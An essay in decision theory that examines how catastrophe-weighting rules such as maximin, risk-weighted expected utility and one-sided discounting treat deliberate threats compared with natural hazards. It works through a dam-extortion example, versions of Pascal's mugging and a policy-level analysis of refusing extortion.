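# Deliberate threats and natural hazards in decision rules that give catastrophe extra weight

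## Natural hazards, deliberate threats and rules that give catastrophe extra weight

Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a government) should choose when it does not know what each option will bring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) begins with the orthodox rule, under which the agent gives every possible outcome a number for how good it is, its utility. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds the products, then picks the option with the highest total, its expected utility. Some philosophers and regulators think this rule gives disaster too little weight. They have proposed or explored others, here called catastrophe-weighting rules, under which a very bad outcome counts for more than its probability times its harm, or must be considered however improbable it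 becomes. These rules make good sense for earthquakes, floods and failing machinery, but they also leave an opening for anyone who can threaten a disaster and demand something for not causing it. The question is whether an agent can close that opening and still take earthquakes as seriously as before.

### Two letters to a water authority

Suppose a water authority receives two letters. In one, an engineer writes that a dam above a city has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing this year, that a failure would kill 100,000 people, and that a repair would remove the danger. In the other, a stranger demands the cost of the repair and threatens to destroy the dam if the authority does not pay. After investigating, the authority estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that the stranger is both able and willing to do it. In both cases, the expected loss if the authority does not pay is 100,000 ÷ 10,000, or 10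 deaths. The same money would save one life if the authority spent it on its other safety work.

We consider each letter separately and assume that payment works, meaning that the repair holds and the stranger takes the money and never writes again. An authority that minimises expected deaths pays in both cases, because it accepts 1 expected death to avoid 10. It would therefore pay the stranger this price even without giving catastrophe extra weight. The extra weight raises the price the stranger can get, as the arithmetic below will show.

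The engineer has sent a warning, which is a statement that a harm will follow, made by someone who has not arranged the harm to extract compliance. The danger the engineer describes is a natural hazard, a possible harm that nobody makes conditional on the agent's response. The term covers accidents as well as acts of nature, so a corroding sluice gate counts. The stranger has made a deliberate threat, which is a harm that someone undertakes to cause unless the agent meets a demand. Handing over some or all of the money would be a concession. In ordinary English a flood can also be a "threat", but here the word has only the narrow sense. The two letters are clear cases. Philosophers dispute where the line falls in others, mainly because they disagree about the baseline, the situation with which one compares a proposal to decide whether it makes the recipient worse off or better off.

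A policy is a settled way of responding to every case of a kind, rather than a choice in a single case. "Repair any dam when the expected deaths exceed the price" is a policy, and so is "never pay anyone who threatens a dam", which is a refusal policy. The distinction hardly matters for the sluice gate, because steel corrodes at the same rate whatever the authority's policy is. But the stranger may have written only because of what people expect the authority to do.

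### Three catastrophe-weighting rules

An agent who follows maximin, the bluntest of these rules, picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, borrows an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner in which option A brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. An agent who follows maximin takes B whatever the odds. An authority that follows maximin and receives the engineer's letter compares the worst that can happen if it does nothing, 100,000 deaths, with the worst that can happen if it pays, the equivalent of 1 death. It therefore pays, and it also pays when it receives the stranger's letter, because the two numbers are the same.

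That verdict holds only if payment removes the worst case. If a repaired dam could still burst, or the stranger could take the money and destroy the dam anyway, the worst outcome of paying is 100,000 deaths plus the lost sum, slightly worse than the worst outcome of not paying. An authority following maximin would then pay nobody, even if the repair cut the danger a thousandfold. This is one reason to doubt that maximin could serve as a general rule, and its better-known advocates have not offered it as one. John Rawls reserved it for situations with three features: the chooser cannot assign probabilities, cares little for anything above a guaranteed minimum, and might otherwise end up with something intolerable. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" and finds it attractive only under special conditions.

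None of these limits distinguishes the two letters. Gardiner would have regulators consider only "credible threats", by which he means realistic dangers of any origin, and at 1 in 10,000 the stranger's threat is as credible as the corrosion. Sunstein lists both pandemics and terrorism among the problems to which maximin reasoning might apply. If anything, Rawls's condition about probabilities fits the stranger better, because engineers have records of dam failures, whereas the authority's figure for an anonymous letter-writer is closer to a guess.

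Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, offers a more graduated rule. Besides utilities and probabilities, the agent in Buchak's theory has a risk function, r, which measures how much the best portion of the possible outcomes matters to the agent's choice. List the outcomes of a gamble from worst, x₁, to best, xₙ, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ and utilities u. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is then

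REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, then adds each gain in utility from one outcome to the next best, weighted by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the sum is ordinary expected utility. If r curves upward, as r(x) = x² does, uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, and the agent is risk-avoidant. Buchak's example compares a start-up with a 20% chance of utility 1, 50% of 4, 29% of 6 and 1% of 7 to a dull job with a certain utility of 4. The start-up's expected utility is 4.01, slightly above the job's. Under r(x) = x², its value drops to 1 + (0.8² × 3) + (0.3² × 2) + (0.01² × 1) = 3.10, so the agent strongly prefers the job.

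For the dam, let utility be minus the number of deaths and let r(x) = x⁵. An authority that does not pay is sure of nothing better than −100,000, and with probability 0.9999 it does better than that by 100,000:

REU of not paying = −100,000 + (0.9999⁵ × 100,000) ≈ −49.99

Paying gives −1 for certain, so the authority pays the engineer, and the same calculation leads it to pay the stranger. The rule counts the small chance of disaster about five times over, because 1 − (1 − p)⁵ is very close to 5p when p is small. (At even odds the multiple is a little under two, so the extra weight falls mainly on rare disasters.) An authority that minimises expected deaths stops paying once the price reaches the equivalent of 10 deaths, whereas this one keeps paying up to nearly 50. A cautious regulator wants that additional range for ageing dams, but the stranger can exploit all of it by raising the demand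 to the equivalent of 49 deaths and still being paid.

Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, reports Buchak's remark that maximin is an extreme form of the same sensitivity to risk. If r is 0 for every probability below 1, improvements over the worst outcome get no weight, so only the worst outcome counts. Buchak does not go that far, because she thinks any chance of a better result ought to count for something.

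Other philosophers would have agents ignore very small probabilities. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, cite Nicholas Smith's principle that every decision has some probability threshold below which a rational agent need not consider outcomes. Smith's principle covers both gains and losses. A lopsided version, which we can call one-sided discounting, ignores improbable gains but still counts improbable losses. It matches the common attitude of someone who dismisses lottery tickets but insures the house. Two definitions in Russell (2021), *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, help make the idea precise. Under Positive Fanaticism, for any sure good and any probability above zero, there is some greater good that is better to have at that probability. Under Negative Fanaticism, for any sure loss and any probability above zero, there is some greater loss so bad that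 the sure loss is better than that probability of the greater one. Russell thinks it natural, "though not logically inevitable", that the two should go together. An agent who discounts in this one-sided way accepts Negative Fanaticism and rejects Positive Fanaticism.

With a threshold of 1 in 1,000, a 1 in 10,000 chance counts as improbable. One-sided discounting still counts the 10 expected deaths because they are losses, so the price is 1 and the authority pays both the engineer and the stranger. Under Smith's symmetric principle, with the same threshold, the authority could ignore both letters and let the dam corrode. Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on the period over which it is measured. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference page *Pascal's mugging* (2022) gives the example of a 1 in 100 risk per century, which is also a risk of 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. The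 engineer's 1 in 10,000 per year is about 1 in 3.65 million per day, so a negligent authority could dismiss the risk every day as too small to act on. One-sided discounting avoids this problem for losses, which is much of its appeal.

### Why the cause of the danger drops out

In all these calculations the authority used only a list of outcomes with their probabilities and its own settings, which were a risk function under Buchak's theory, and a threshold and a zero point (the dam standing, the money unspent) under one-sided discounting. None of these inputs specifies whether corrosion or a person would bring the dam down. A rule is source-neutral if an agent who follows it treats equal probabilities of equal harms alike, whatever causes them. All three rules are source-neutral, so an authority that follows any of them pays the stranger whenever it pays the engineer. Changing the settings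 does not avoid this, because a flatter risk function or a cruder threshold that made the authority refuse the stranger would also make it neglect the dam.

Many rules besides these three have this property. Russell calls two prospects stochastically equivalent when they give every outcome the same probability, and states the principle that such prospects are equally good. Combined with the idea that a prospect is better if it turns out better in every case, this implies stochastic dominance, the principle that one prospect is better than another if it offers at least as great a chance of doing at least that well for every level of outcome, and a greater chance for some level. Russell describes stochastic dominance as fairly uncontroversial, even among critics of expected utility such as Buchak.

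The one option left to an authority that hates extortion is to change how it describes the outcomes. Buchak describes outcomes so as "to include everything that the individual cares about", and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most contemporary authors do likewise. The authority may therefore rank "city safe, extortionist richer" below "city safe, dam repaired", and the letters are then no longer equivalent. But to refuse the stranger, an authority that minimises expected deaths must dislike yielding as much as 9 further deaths. With r(x) = x⁵ the figure is about 49, and under maximin it is 99,999. The more weight an agent gives to catastrophe, the more it must dislike yielding before it can refuse, and a stranger can overcome any fixed dislike by threatening a large enough city.

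### The two founding versions of Pascal's mugging

Philosophers have discussed this kind of exploitation mostly through a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging. It is named after Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to live as if God exists, but it uses only finite stakes. Its two original versions differ greatly in what they imply for rules that give catastrophe extra weight.

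The name and the earlier version come from Yudkowsky's (2007) blog post *Pascal's Mugging*. In it, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world, supposedly a computer simulation, to create and kill 3^^^^3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, and 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with that many threes. Yudkowsky had in mind Solomonoff induction, a formal theory of reasoning in which a hypothesis loses probability as the shortest program that describes it grows longer. Another arrow barely lengthens the program but vastly increases the number of victims, so the mugger can raise the stakes much faster than the listener's disbelief can grow. Yudkowsky worried that an AI built to reason this way would let such claims override everything else. He offered no solution, and asked whether the human reluctance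 to pay was "an instinct to resist exploitation by arguments 'anyone could make'". A reader commented that anyone who took such threats seriously would be at the mercy of whoever asserted a big enough number, and that other people would find out.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) credits Yudkowsky with the name but rewrites the case as a dialogue in which the threat fails. The mugger demands Pascal's wallet, which holds 10 livres, and threatens to shoot, but Pascal points out that the mugger has no gun. The mugger then offers to bring back double the money tomorrow, then ten times as much. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger is honest at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the money. Pascal sensibly replies that larger promises are less believable, and he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. The mugger then claims magical powers. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has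 them and would keep a promise to use them at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days for the wallet, whose contents are worth one happy day to Pascal. In expectation, Pascal would gain 100 happy days and lose one. He values happy days in proportion to their number, without limit, and can find no flaw in the mathematics, so he hands over the wallet.

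The gun threat fails here because the mugger has no gun. Pascal doesn't object to threats, and his calculation would have given the same result if the mugger had threatened to take away 10¹⁸ happy days by magic instead of promising them. The two versions are therefore easy to confuse, and *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) does so when it attributes a threat of astronomical punishment to both writers.

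An agent who practises one-sided discounting refuses Bostrom's mugger but pays Yudkowsky's. Bostrom's mugger promises a gain at odds of 1 in 10 quadrillion, which the agent rounds to nothing. Yudkowsky's mugger threatens a loss, which the agent counts in full, so it hands over the five dollars. The other two rules lean the same way. A maximin agent refuses Bostrom's mugger because the worst result of trading is losing the money and getting nothing back, and it pays Yudkowsky's mugger if payment removes the worst case. With r(x) = x⁵, the promised days get a weight of (10⁻¹⁶)⁵, or 10⁻⁸⁰, so they are worth less than one day unless the mugger promises more than 10⁸⁰ of them. A threatened loss of 10¹⁸ days at the same odds gets five times its expected value, or 500 days, against the one day that the money is worth.

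| Rule | Engineer's letter | Stranger's letter | Magical offer of 10¹⁸ happy days | Magical threat to remove 10¹⁸ happy days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | pay | pay | pay | pay |
| Maximin | pay | pay | refuse | pay |
| Risk-weighted, r(x) = x⁵ | pay | pay | refuse | pay |
| One-sided discounting | pay | pay | refuse | pay |
| Symmetric discounting below 1 in a million | pay | pay | refuse | refuse |

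Giving catastrophe extra weight thus protects an agent from extravagant promises but exposes it to extravagant threats, and a mugger who knows which rule the victim follows will choose between a promise and a threat accordingly. Symmetric discounting protects against both magicians but not against the stranger at the water authority, whose threat has a probability of 1 in 10,000, which is too high to ignore.

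The same is largely true of other replies to the mugging. Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" reply in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. For every mugger who would reward payment, there may be another, equally likely, who would reward refusal, so the two cancel out. Another reply holds that the probability of someone's claim falls in proportion to the number of people they claim to be able to affect. Both replies work when there is almost no evidence for the mugger's claim. But the authority has investigated its stranger and found an ordinary small probability, and it has no reason to suspect a second stranger who will destroy the dam if it does pay.

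The difference that Yudkowsky's commenter noticed remains. In an online discussion, *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, a participant observed that a mugging needs another agent who acts strategically to get something from the victim. The participant guessed that a decision rule that took more account of such interactions could avoid the mugging, but made no concrete proposal. People who think about the two letters have since taken roughly three positions. On the source-neutral view, only probability and harm matter, so an authority that would repair the dam at a given price should pay the stranger the same price whenever the odds, the harm and the effects of paying are equal. On the policy view, the authority should choose among general ways of responding, because a reputation for paying strangers can bring more letters, while a reputation for repairing dams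 does not cause more corrosion. On the responsibility view, the stranger is responsible for the deaths that the stranger causes, and the authority may refuse to pay to prevent them, even though it would be to blame for deaths from a dam it had failed to repair.

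## The view that only probability and harm matter

Someone who holds the source-neutral view can hate extortion as much as anyone, but thinks that hatred should not enter the calculation. To answer either letter, the water authority needs to know how likely the disaster is if it does not pay, how much paying would lower that likelihood, and what else would follow from paying. If it then treats the danger differently because a person rather than corrosion is causing it, it will sometimes let people die whom it could have saved at the same price.

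### Equal deaths at equal prices

The dam's failure would kill the 100,000 people below it whether the cause was sabotage or corrosion. Suppose the two letters are otherwise alike, and the authority pays the engineer who warns of corrosion but refuses the stranger who threatens sabotage. By refusing, it accepts 10 expected deaths so that the money can save one life elsewhere. A resident might ask why the authority protected the next valley from rust but did not protect this one from a saboteur. The authority could answer only by citing the character of someone the resident has never met.

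The oddity is clearer if a clerk opens one of the letters and passes on only the odds, the death toll and the price. An authority that takes the source-neutral view would pay without finding out which letter it was. One that cares about the source would have a reason to spend money finding out, although the answer cannot change how many people payment would save.

This argument is strong against anyone who thinks that deaths from sabotage are less bad, but few people think that. A critic who holds the responsibility view can agree that the deaths are equally bad and still deny that the authority has an equally strong duty to prevent them, so the number of deaths cannot settle the dispute.

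### What the ordinary probabilities already include

In real cases everything else is seldom equal, and a defender of the source-neutral view can put the differences into the arithmetic. Let p be the probability of disaster if the authority does not pay, q the probability if it does, H the number of deaths, c the price, and f the expected cost of whatever else the payment brings about, with c and f both measured in deaths. The authority should pay when

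(p − q) × H > c + f

For the engineer's letter, p is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the repair removes 99% of the danger and has no side effects. Payment then prevents 9.9 expected deaths at a cost equivalent to one life. For the stranger's letter, p and H are the same, but suppose that one in four strangers who could destroy the dam would do so even after being paid, so payment prevents only 7.5 expected deaths. Suppose also that news of the payment brings eight more letters, each costing the authority the equivalent of one life to settle. The total cost is then 9, so the authority pays the engineer and refuses the stranger without needing a special clause about threats.

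Adding such a clause would count the same facts twice. Suppose payment would bring only two more letters, and paying would lose 3 expected lives but save 7.5. Paying is then well worth it. An authority that counted threatened harms at a third of their size, on the grounds that paying encourages extortion, would value the benefit at 2.5 and refuse. It would give up a net 4.5 expected lives because of letters it had already counted in the 3 lives lost.

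A commenter in the online discussion *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging* reasons in much this way. The commenter would give five dollars towards a system for deflecting a meteor under some circumstances, but would refuse a mugger if paying seemed likely to "turn me into a utility pump for lots of people", meaning someone anybody could extract value from at will. The commenter would probably pay if the threat were unique, as with the meteor, and objects to paying an ordinary mugger because more muggers might follow.

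This reasoning has two weak points. First, f is usually a guess. An authority that wants to refuse can raise its estimate of future letters until the calculation favors refusal, and outsiders will find that hard to check. Second, f includes only what follows from the present payment. If the payment stays secret and the stranger emigrates the next day, f is zero and the authority should pay, even if the stranger wrote only because the authority was known to reason this way. The defender says that refusing at that point cannot undo the letter and only brings on the harm. People who think the authority should choose among policies dispute this step.

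### Why naming a disaster is weak evidence for it

The engineer reports on whichever dam is corroding. The stranger can name any disaster, and a bluffer will name a frightening one. Because the letters come to be written in different ways, the disasters they describe can have very different probabilities.

Suppose a million people each write a letter threatening one of 50 possible disasters, and 100 of them, or 1 in 10,000, are both able and willing to carry out their threats. Each of the 100 could cause just one of the disasters. If their abilities are spread evenly, two of them could destroy the dam, and both name it in their letters. The other 999,900 writers are bluffing, and half of them name the dam because its destruction would kill the most people. The dam is therefore named in 499,952 letters, of which two are genuine. When an authority receives one of these letters, the probability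 that the threat is genuine is about 1 in 250,000. The expected loss is 0.4 deaths, which is less than the price of 1 and one twenty-fifth of the loss the engineer describes.

In this example, naming the dam only doubled the probability, from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 250,000. The engineer's report raises it much more. If one dam of this type in a million fails each year, and inspectors are 100 times more likely to report this kind of corrosion in a dam that is about to fail than in a sound one, the report raises the probability to about 1 in 10,000.

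Hiller and Hasan argue that a mugger's words can even lower the probability of what the mugger claims. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the odds that the mugger has magical powers should change by the ratio

P(mugging | powers) ÷ P(mugging | no powers)

Someone with the power to hand out quadrillions of happy days would have little reason to demand a wallet, so the ratio is below 1. Hiller and Hasan conclude, against Bostrom and Yudkowsky, that the mugger's testimony should not raise Pascal's confidence at all. The same reasoning applies to the dam. If nine in ten of the people who really could destroy it would demand far more than the cost of a repair, while bluffers would demand only that cost, the probability falls again, to about 1 in 2.5 million.

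The argument suits the source-neutral view well because it does not depend on the letter being a threat. If a building contractor hoping to win the repair work looked through 50 dams and wrote about the most alarming one, the authority should discount that warning for the same reason.

Discounting for bluffs protects some agents much better than others. At 1 in 250,000, the authority that minimises expected deaths refuses to pay. The risk-weighted authority with r(x) = x⁵ counts the 0.4 expected deaths as about 2, so it still pays a price of 1. A maximin authority ignores probabilities, so the discount doesn't affect it. The stranger can also supply better evidence, such as a photograph taken inside the dam's control room, which few bluffers could produce. In the original example, the authority had already investigated and settled on 1 in 10,000. That figure includes any discount for bluffing,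 so on the source-neutral view the authority should pay.

### Muggings without a mugger

Even if the authority adopted a clause against threats, it would still face the problem that made Pascal's mugging famous, because that problem can arise without a mugger.

In the same online discussion, a commenter called Kindly pointed out that readers could already assign some probability to Kindly's torturing an immense number of people. Kindly doubted that a few "cheap and familiar" sentences demanding five dollars would change that probability much. If so, anyone the threat would persuade could have been persuaded earlier by imagining it: "you can mug yourself just fine without my help." Another participant replied that with 3^^^3 lives at stake, a shift of one part in a googolplex (1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros) would be enough to decide the matter. Kindly answered that so small a shift is decisive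 only if the reasons for and against paying were already balanced to within one part in a googolplex. If they were not, the agent's choices already depended on some other remote disaster before anyone made the threat.

A third comment gives the example that the existence of monotheistic religions is weak evidence for a god who tortures people eternally for stealing from the cookie jar, so perhaps one ought to destroy all cookie jars. The commenter thinks that some hypothesis would outweigh the others, but does not think it would be this one.

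Hiller and Hasan's mugger argues the same way, asking people to imagine that the next person they meet is the mugger in disguise and to hand over their wallet. Their "many muggers" reply handles this fairly well, since it is as easy to imagine a god who loves cookie jars as one who hates them. Kindly's worry about exact balance remains, but it concerns possibilities that are purely invented.

*Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, by Balfour, presents the harder case, which includes some evidence. A descendant of Pascal, also called Pascal, is drinking in a pub. Like Bostrom's Pascal, this descendant maximises expected utility with no upper limit, but also counts everyone's happiness equally. A stranger says that humanity will perish unless Pascal buys the stranger a pint. Pascal suspects a mugging, but the stranger insists that this is a warning. The stranger hands over real academic work on human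 extinction by Bostrom, Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead, which Pascal checks online. According to this work, the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. With a billion people alive at a time, about 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) people could still live.

The rest of the story is deliberately absurd. A secret organisation is preparing a plague that would kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and it needs another £2 for its electricity bill to finish the vaccine that would stop the plague. Pascal puts the chance of the plague at 1 in a billion and the chance that the brewery story is true, if the plague is real, at 1 in a million. The combined chance is 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), so buying the pint saves 10 lives in expectation. Pascal then objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out early from some other cause, which cuts the expected saving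 to a tenth of a life. At 20,000 days to a life, that is still 2,000 days (Balfour's dialogue gives 200, apparently a slip), and Pascal buys the pint.

A clause against deliberate threats does not apply here, because the organisation wants nothing from Pascal and would release the plague whatever he did. The person at the bar has not arranged the plague and only wants a drink. A wider clause, against acting on stories told by people who stand to gain, would protect Pascal in the pub, but Balfour answers that in the second half of the dialogue, where the stranger promises to leave Pascal alone and predicts that "the future of humanity itself" will do the mugging from now on. For example, driving to one shop might mean a collision with an envoy who is about to secure a peace treaty. Pascal responds with an equally silly story about the other shop, whose orange branding might put some future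 leader in an aggressive mood. The stranger agrees that such stories can be told about every action but denies that they are all equally plausible, and with stakes this high, even the smallest difference in probability determines which action Pascal should take. He would have to spend every waking moment working out which action was least likely to end the species, and might even have to commit murder if that turned out to be the one.

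Hiller and Hasan reject the conclusion because they think at least some of Balfour's risks cancel out. They concede that their reply covers only risks matched by an equally weighty chance of doing good. They would still count the risk from a frivolous drive, for instance, because its greenhouse gas emissions are more likely to do harm than good.

Balfour's case supports the source-neutral view up to a point. It shows that tiny probabilities of vast harm are a difficulty for anyone who gives them full weight, and that a clause about threats doesn't remove most of that difficulty. Whatever solves Pascal's problem with the two shops might also solve the water authority's problem with the stranger, which would make the clause unnecessary. But it might not, because the stranger's threat is too probable to ignore and no opposite possibility cancels it out. A clause can be worth having for the stranger's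 case even if it makes no difference to the pub case.

### Whether the distinction comes from bias

People may distinguish threats from hazards only because malice distorts their judgement. The commenter who wrote about the cookie jars suspected this, and suggested that Yudkowsky's mugger triggers evolved "anti-cheating adaptations" in humans, which are a poor reason for refusing to pay.

The best-known experimental evidence for a distortion comes from *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), by the Princeton psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske. In one study, 80 people read about a chief executive whose bad investment cut the employees' pay. Some read that it was a mistake, and others that the executive had done it on purpose to make the staff work harder for future profits. The loss was the same in both versions, but those told it was deliberate rated the harm 39%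 higher on a scale from 0 to 100, according to Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment*.

A rating of harm might include disapproval, so a study with a correct answer is more telling. Participants read about a town that had run short of water, and then watched a list of losses flash past, such as $80 for medical supplies and $600 for crops. They had to estimate the total, which was $2,862. In one follow-up, with 55 participants, those who believed that nobody had meant to cause the shortage guessed $2,753 on average. Those who believed that a man had deliberately diverted the water guessed $5,120, nearly 80% too much. The Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm* reports that the error persisted when the researchers paid people for accuracy, and also when they gave participants a separate space in which to record punitive damages. (The Association describes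 the unintended shortage as a drought, and Scientific American as an accidental diversion. Either way it is a natural hazard in the sense used here.)

Ames and Fiske argue that people magnify intended harms because they are motivated to blame. In later experiments, reported in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015), they found that people who had read about an intended harm freely chose blaming and punishing over other appealing tasks. Blame may not be the whole explanation. In *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*, Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher found that people expected a video to provoke stronger reactions when they had picked it themselves than when a computer had picked it at random, even when the video was pleasant.

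Another team reached the same basic finding with a different method. Baez, Patiño-Sáenz and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of legal expertise on moral decision-making biases*, gave 45 criminal judges, 60 criminal attorneys and 64 people without legal training short stories in which the main character caused identical damage either on purpose or by accident. All three groups rated the intended harms as more severe. The judges and attorneys rated intended harms about the same as the untrained group did but rated accidental harms as less severe, so legal experience if anything widened the gap.

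According to Vanderbilt Law School, a nationally representative study by its economist W. Kip Viscusi found that Americans valued preventing deaths from terrorism almost twice as much as preventing deaths from natural disasters. But they valued preventing traffic deaths about as much as preventing terrorism deaths, and hardly any traffic deaths are deliberate, so malice cannot be the only factor. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that people based their priorities for anti-terrorism budgets on how severe and upsetting an attack would be, and gave little weight to how likely it was.

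All this counts heavily against an authority that spends more on preventing sabotage than on preventing corrosion when the two are equally likely, but very little against one that refuses to give in to the saboteur. If people see intended harms as larger than they are, the bias should make them more willing to give in to the stranger. An authority that overestimated the deaths from the stranger's flood by 80% would sacrifice up to 18 lives to prevent 10 deaths. Resentment might still explain some refusals, and so might the evolved instinct against cheats that the commenter describes. But if that instinct evolved because exploitable people lost out, it could be responding to a real disadvantage of giving in, and its origin does not show whether that disadvantage is present in a given case.

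### Threats too large to discount

Each device the defender of the source-neutral view has used so far lowers the probability, or makes giving in worse, by only a limited amount, while the stranger can always threaten a greater harm. If giving in would be as bad as one death, an authority that minimises expected deaths can refuse only if the probability is below 1 in 100,000 when the dam is at stake, and below 1 in a billion when the stranger threatens a plague that would kill a billion people. For a risk-weighted authority with r(x) = x⁵, the threshold for the plague is 1 in 5 billion. Suppose the stranger is a microbiologist with access to a suitable laboratory, and that after an investigation the authority cannot honestly put the probability below 1 in 10 million. The expected loss is then 100 deaths, which the risk-weighted authority counts as 500, and either authority should agree to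 almost anything the microbiologist is likely to demand.

One reply is that the probability always shrinks as fast as the claimed stakes grow. Hiller and Hasan have their Pascal try this. He sets the chance that the mugger will deliver x days of bliss at 1 ÷ (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), so no single promise is worth more than a millionth of a day. He also guesses that the mugger will promise x days with probability 1 in 2ˣ. The mugger then produces a Boss, who claims that for any promise of x days, 2ˣ others are silently making the same promise. The factors of 2ˣ cancel, so the expected value summed over all possible promises grows without limit. Dividing it by 1,000 quadrillion, to reflect doubts about the Boss, leaves it infinite. Pascal can restore a tiny total by making the probabilities fall exponentially, but he admits that his only reason for the new formula is that it gives the answer he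 wants. Hiller and Hasan's own solution is the many-muggers reply, which needs a mirror image that the microbiologist does not have.

Another participant in the online discussion leans towards bounded utility, on which further deaths beyond a certain point add almost nothing to how bad an outcome is. This limits what any mugger can extract, but it also limits concern about plagues that nobody threatens. If the authority's scale stops at the equivalent of a million deaths, a natural pandemic with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a billion people counts as a tenth of a death, and a vaccine that costs as much as the authority would spend to save one life is no longer worth buying. An authority that gives catastrophe extra weight chose its rule to avoid that result.

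The commenter who would help to deflect a meteor noticed that if the numbers justify handing over five dollars, the mugger can change them to justify handing over a house or submitting to a year of slavery. The risk of attracting other muggers seems too weak a reason to refuse when the threat is vast enough, because ordinary losses are trivial beside any conceivable probability of 3^^^^3 deaths. The commenter's stronger reason is that a person who gives in may have nothing left when a later mugger makes a real threat, so the loss from giving in can be as vast as the one threatened. That helps only if later muggers are likely. The commenter expects to give in to a threat that will never recur. Someone who holds the source-neutral view has no ground for answering differently, unless the authority can find some measure, such as lowering the reservoir, that would reduce the deaths from both sabotage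 and corrosion.

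## The view that a danger which responds to one's policy must be judged as a policy

On the source-neutral view, the authority should pay a stranger who sends a threatening letter, will keep the payment secret and will never return. People who hold the policy view object that the stranger wrote because the authority seemed likely to pay, and that a calculation starting when the letter arrives leaves this out. They think the authority should compare policies, and count every threatening letter that a policy of paying attracts, including this one, as a harm of that policy.

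In an online discussion of extortion, one participant doubted that threats need separate treatment, since carrying an umbrella also means giving something up to avoid a harm. Another replied that rain falls whether or not anyone would respond with an umbrella, whereas people make threats because they expect a response. Someone who resolves never to pay extortionists, and lets them know it, may therefore receive fewer threats. Rain is a natural hazard, while an extortionist's threat is a policy-dependent danger, meaning one whose probability changes with what others expect the agent to do about it.

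### How far refusal must cut the number of threats

Suppose a water authority expects letters like the stranger's every year. A known payer receives q₁ threats a year, and a known refuser receives q₀. Each threatener demands D and, if the target refuses, carries out the threat with probability p, causing harm L. Both D and L are measured in deaths. The authority multiplies the expected harm of a catastrophe by w, which is 1 if it minimises expected deaths and about 5 if it uses r(x) = x⁵.

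Assume first that payment always works. A payer hands over D each time, so a policy of paying costs q₁ × D a year. A refuser hands over nothing but bears a weighted expected harm of w × p × L each time, so a policy of refusing costs q₀ × w × p × L. Refusal is better when

q₀ × w × p × L < q₁ × D

and dividing both sides by q₁ × w × p × L gives

q₀ / q₁ < D / (w × p × L)

The left side is the share of threats that someone known to refuse would still receive. The right side is the loss from giving in once, as a fraction of the weighted harm of refusing once.

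For a natural hazard such as corrosion, q₀ and q₁ are equal. The left side is then 1, and doing nothing is better only when D exceeds w × p × L. This is the ordinary comparison the authority used to answer the engineer. The authority can therefore apply the same rule to both letters and treat them differently without a clause about malice.

In the dam example D is 1 and p × L is 10. An authority that minimises expected deaths should refuse if refusal cuts the number of threats more than tenfold. For an authority with w = 5, the cut must be more than fiftyfold. Suppose a known payer would get 20 letters a year and a known refuser 1. Paying then leads to 20 expected deaths a year and refusing to 10, so the authority that minimises expected deaths refuses. The authority with w = 5 counts those 10 deaths as about 50 and pays. Extra weight on catastrophe therefore still allows refusal, but only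 if refusal deters more threats. A maximin agent, for whom w has no limit, could refuse only if refusal stopped the threats altogether.

The fiftyfold figure assumes that only the catastrophe gets extra weight. Under Buchak's rule, this is right when a payer is certain to get letters, because the payments are then a certain cost. If letters are rare, the payments are also an improbable loss, and a risk-weighted agent who compares the two policies in advance gives them extra weight too. With a 1 in 100 chance of a single letter, r(x) = x⁵ multiplies the weight on both the payments and the catastrophe by about 5, and the required cut falls back to roughly tenfold.

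The size of the demand matters as much as the size of the threat. The microbiologist's threatened plague would kill 100 people in expectation. If the demand is equivalent to one life, refusal is the better policy only if it cuts such threats more than a hundredfold for an authority that minimises expected deaths, or more than five-hundredfold for one with w = 5. If the demand is equivalent to 50 lives, a cut of more than half is enough for the first authority, and the second needs a cut of more than tenfold. An extortionist who understands the policy view will therefore threaten a great deal and ask for little.

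Payment can also fail. Let s be the chance that a threatener carries out the threat after taking the money. Paying then costs q₁ × (D + s × w × L), and refusal is better when

q₀ / q₁ < D / (w × p × L) + s / p

If one in four of the strangers who would destroy the dam after a refusal would also destroy it after payment, s / p is 0.25. Refusal then has to cut threats only to 35% of the number a payer receives, or 27% with w = 5. The extra weight makes little difference here, because it also applies to the disasters that payment does not prevent. If payment does not reduce the chance of destruction, s equals p and refusal is better even if it deters nobody.

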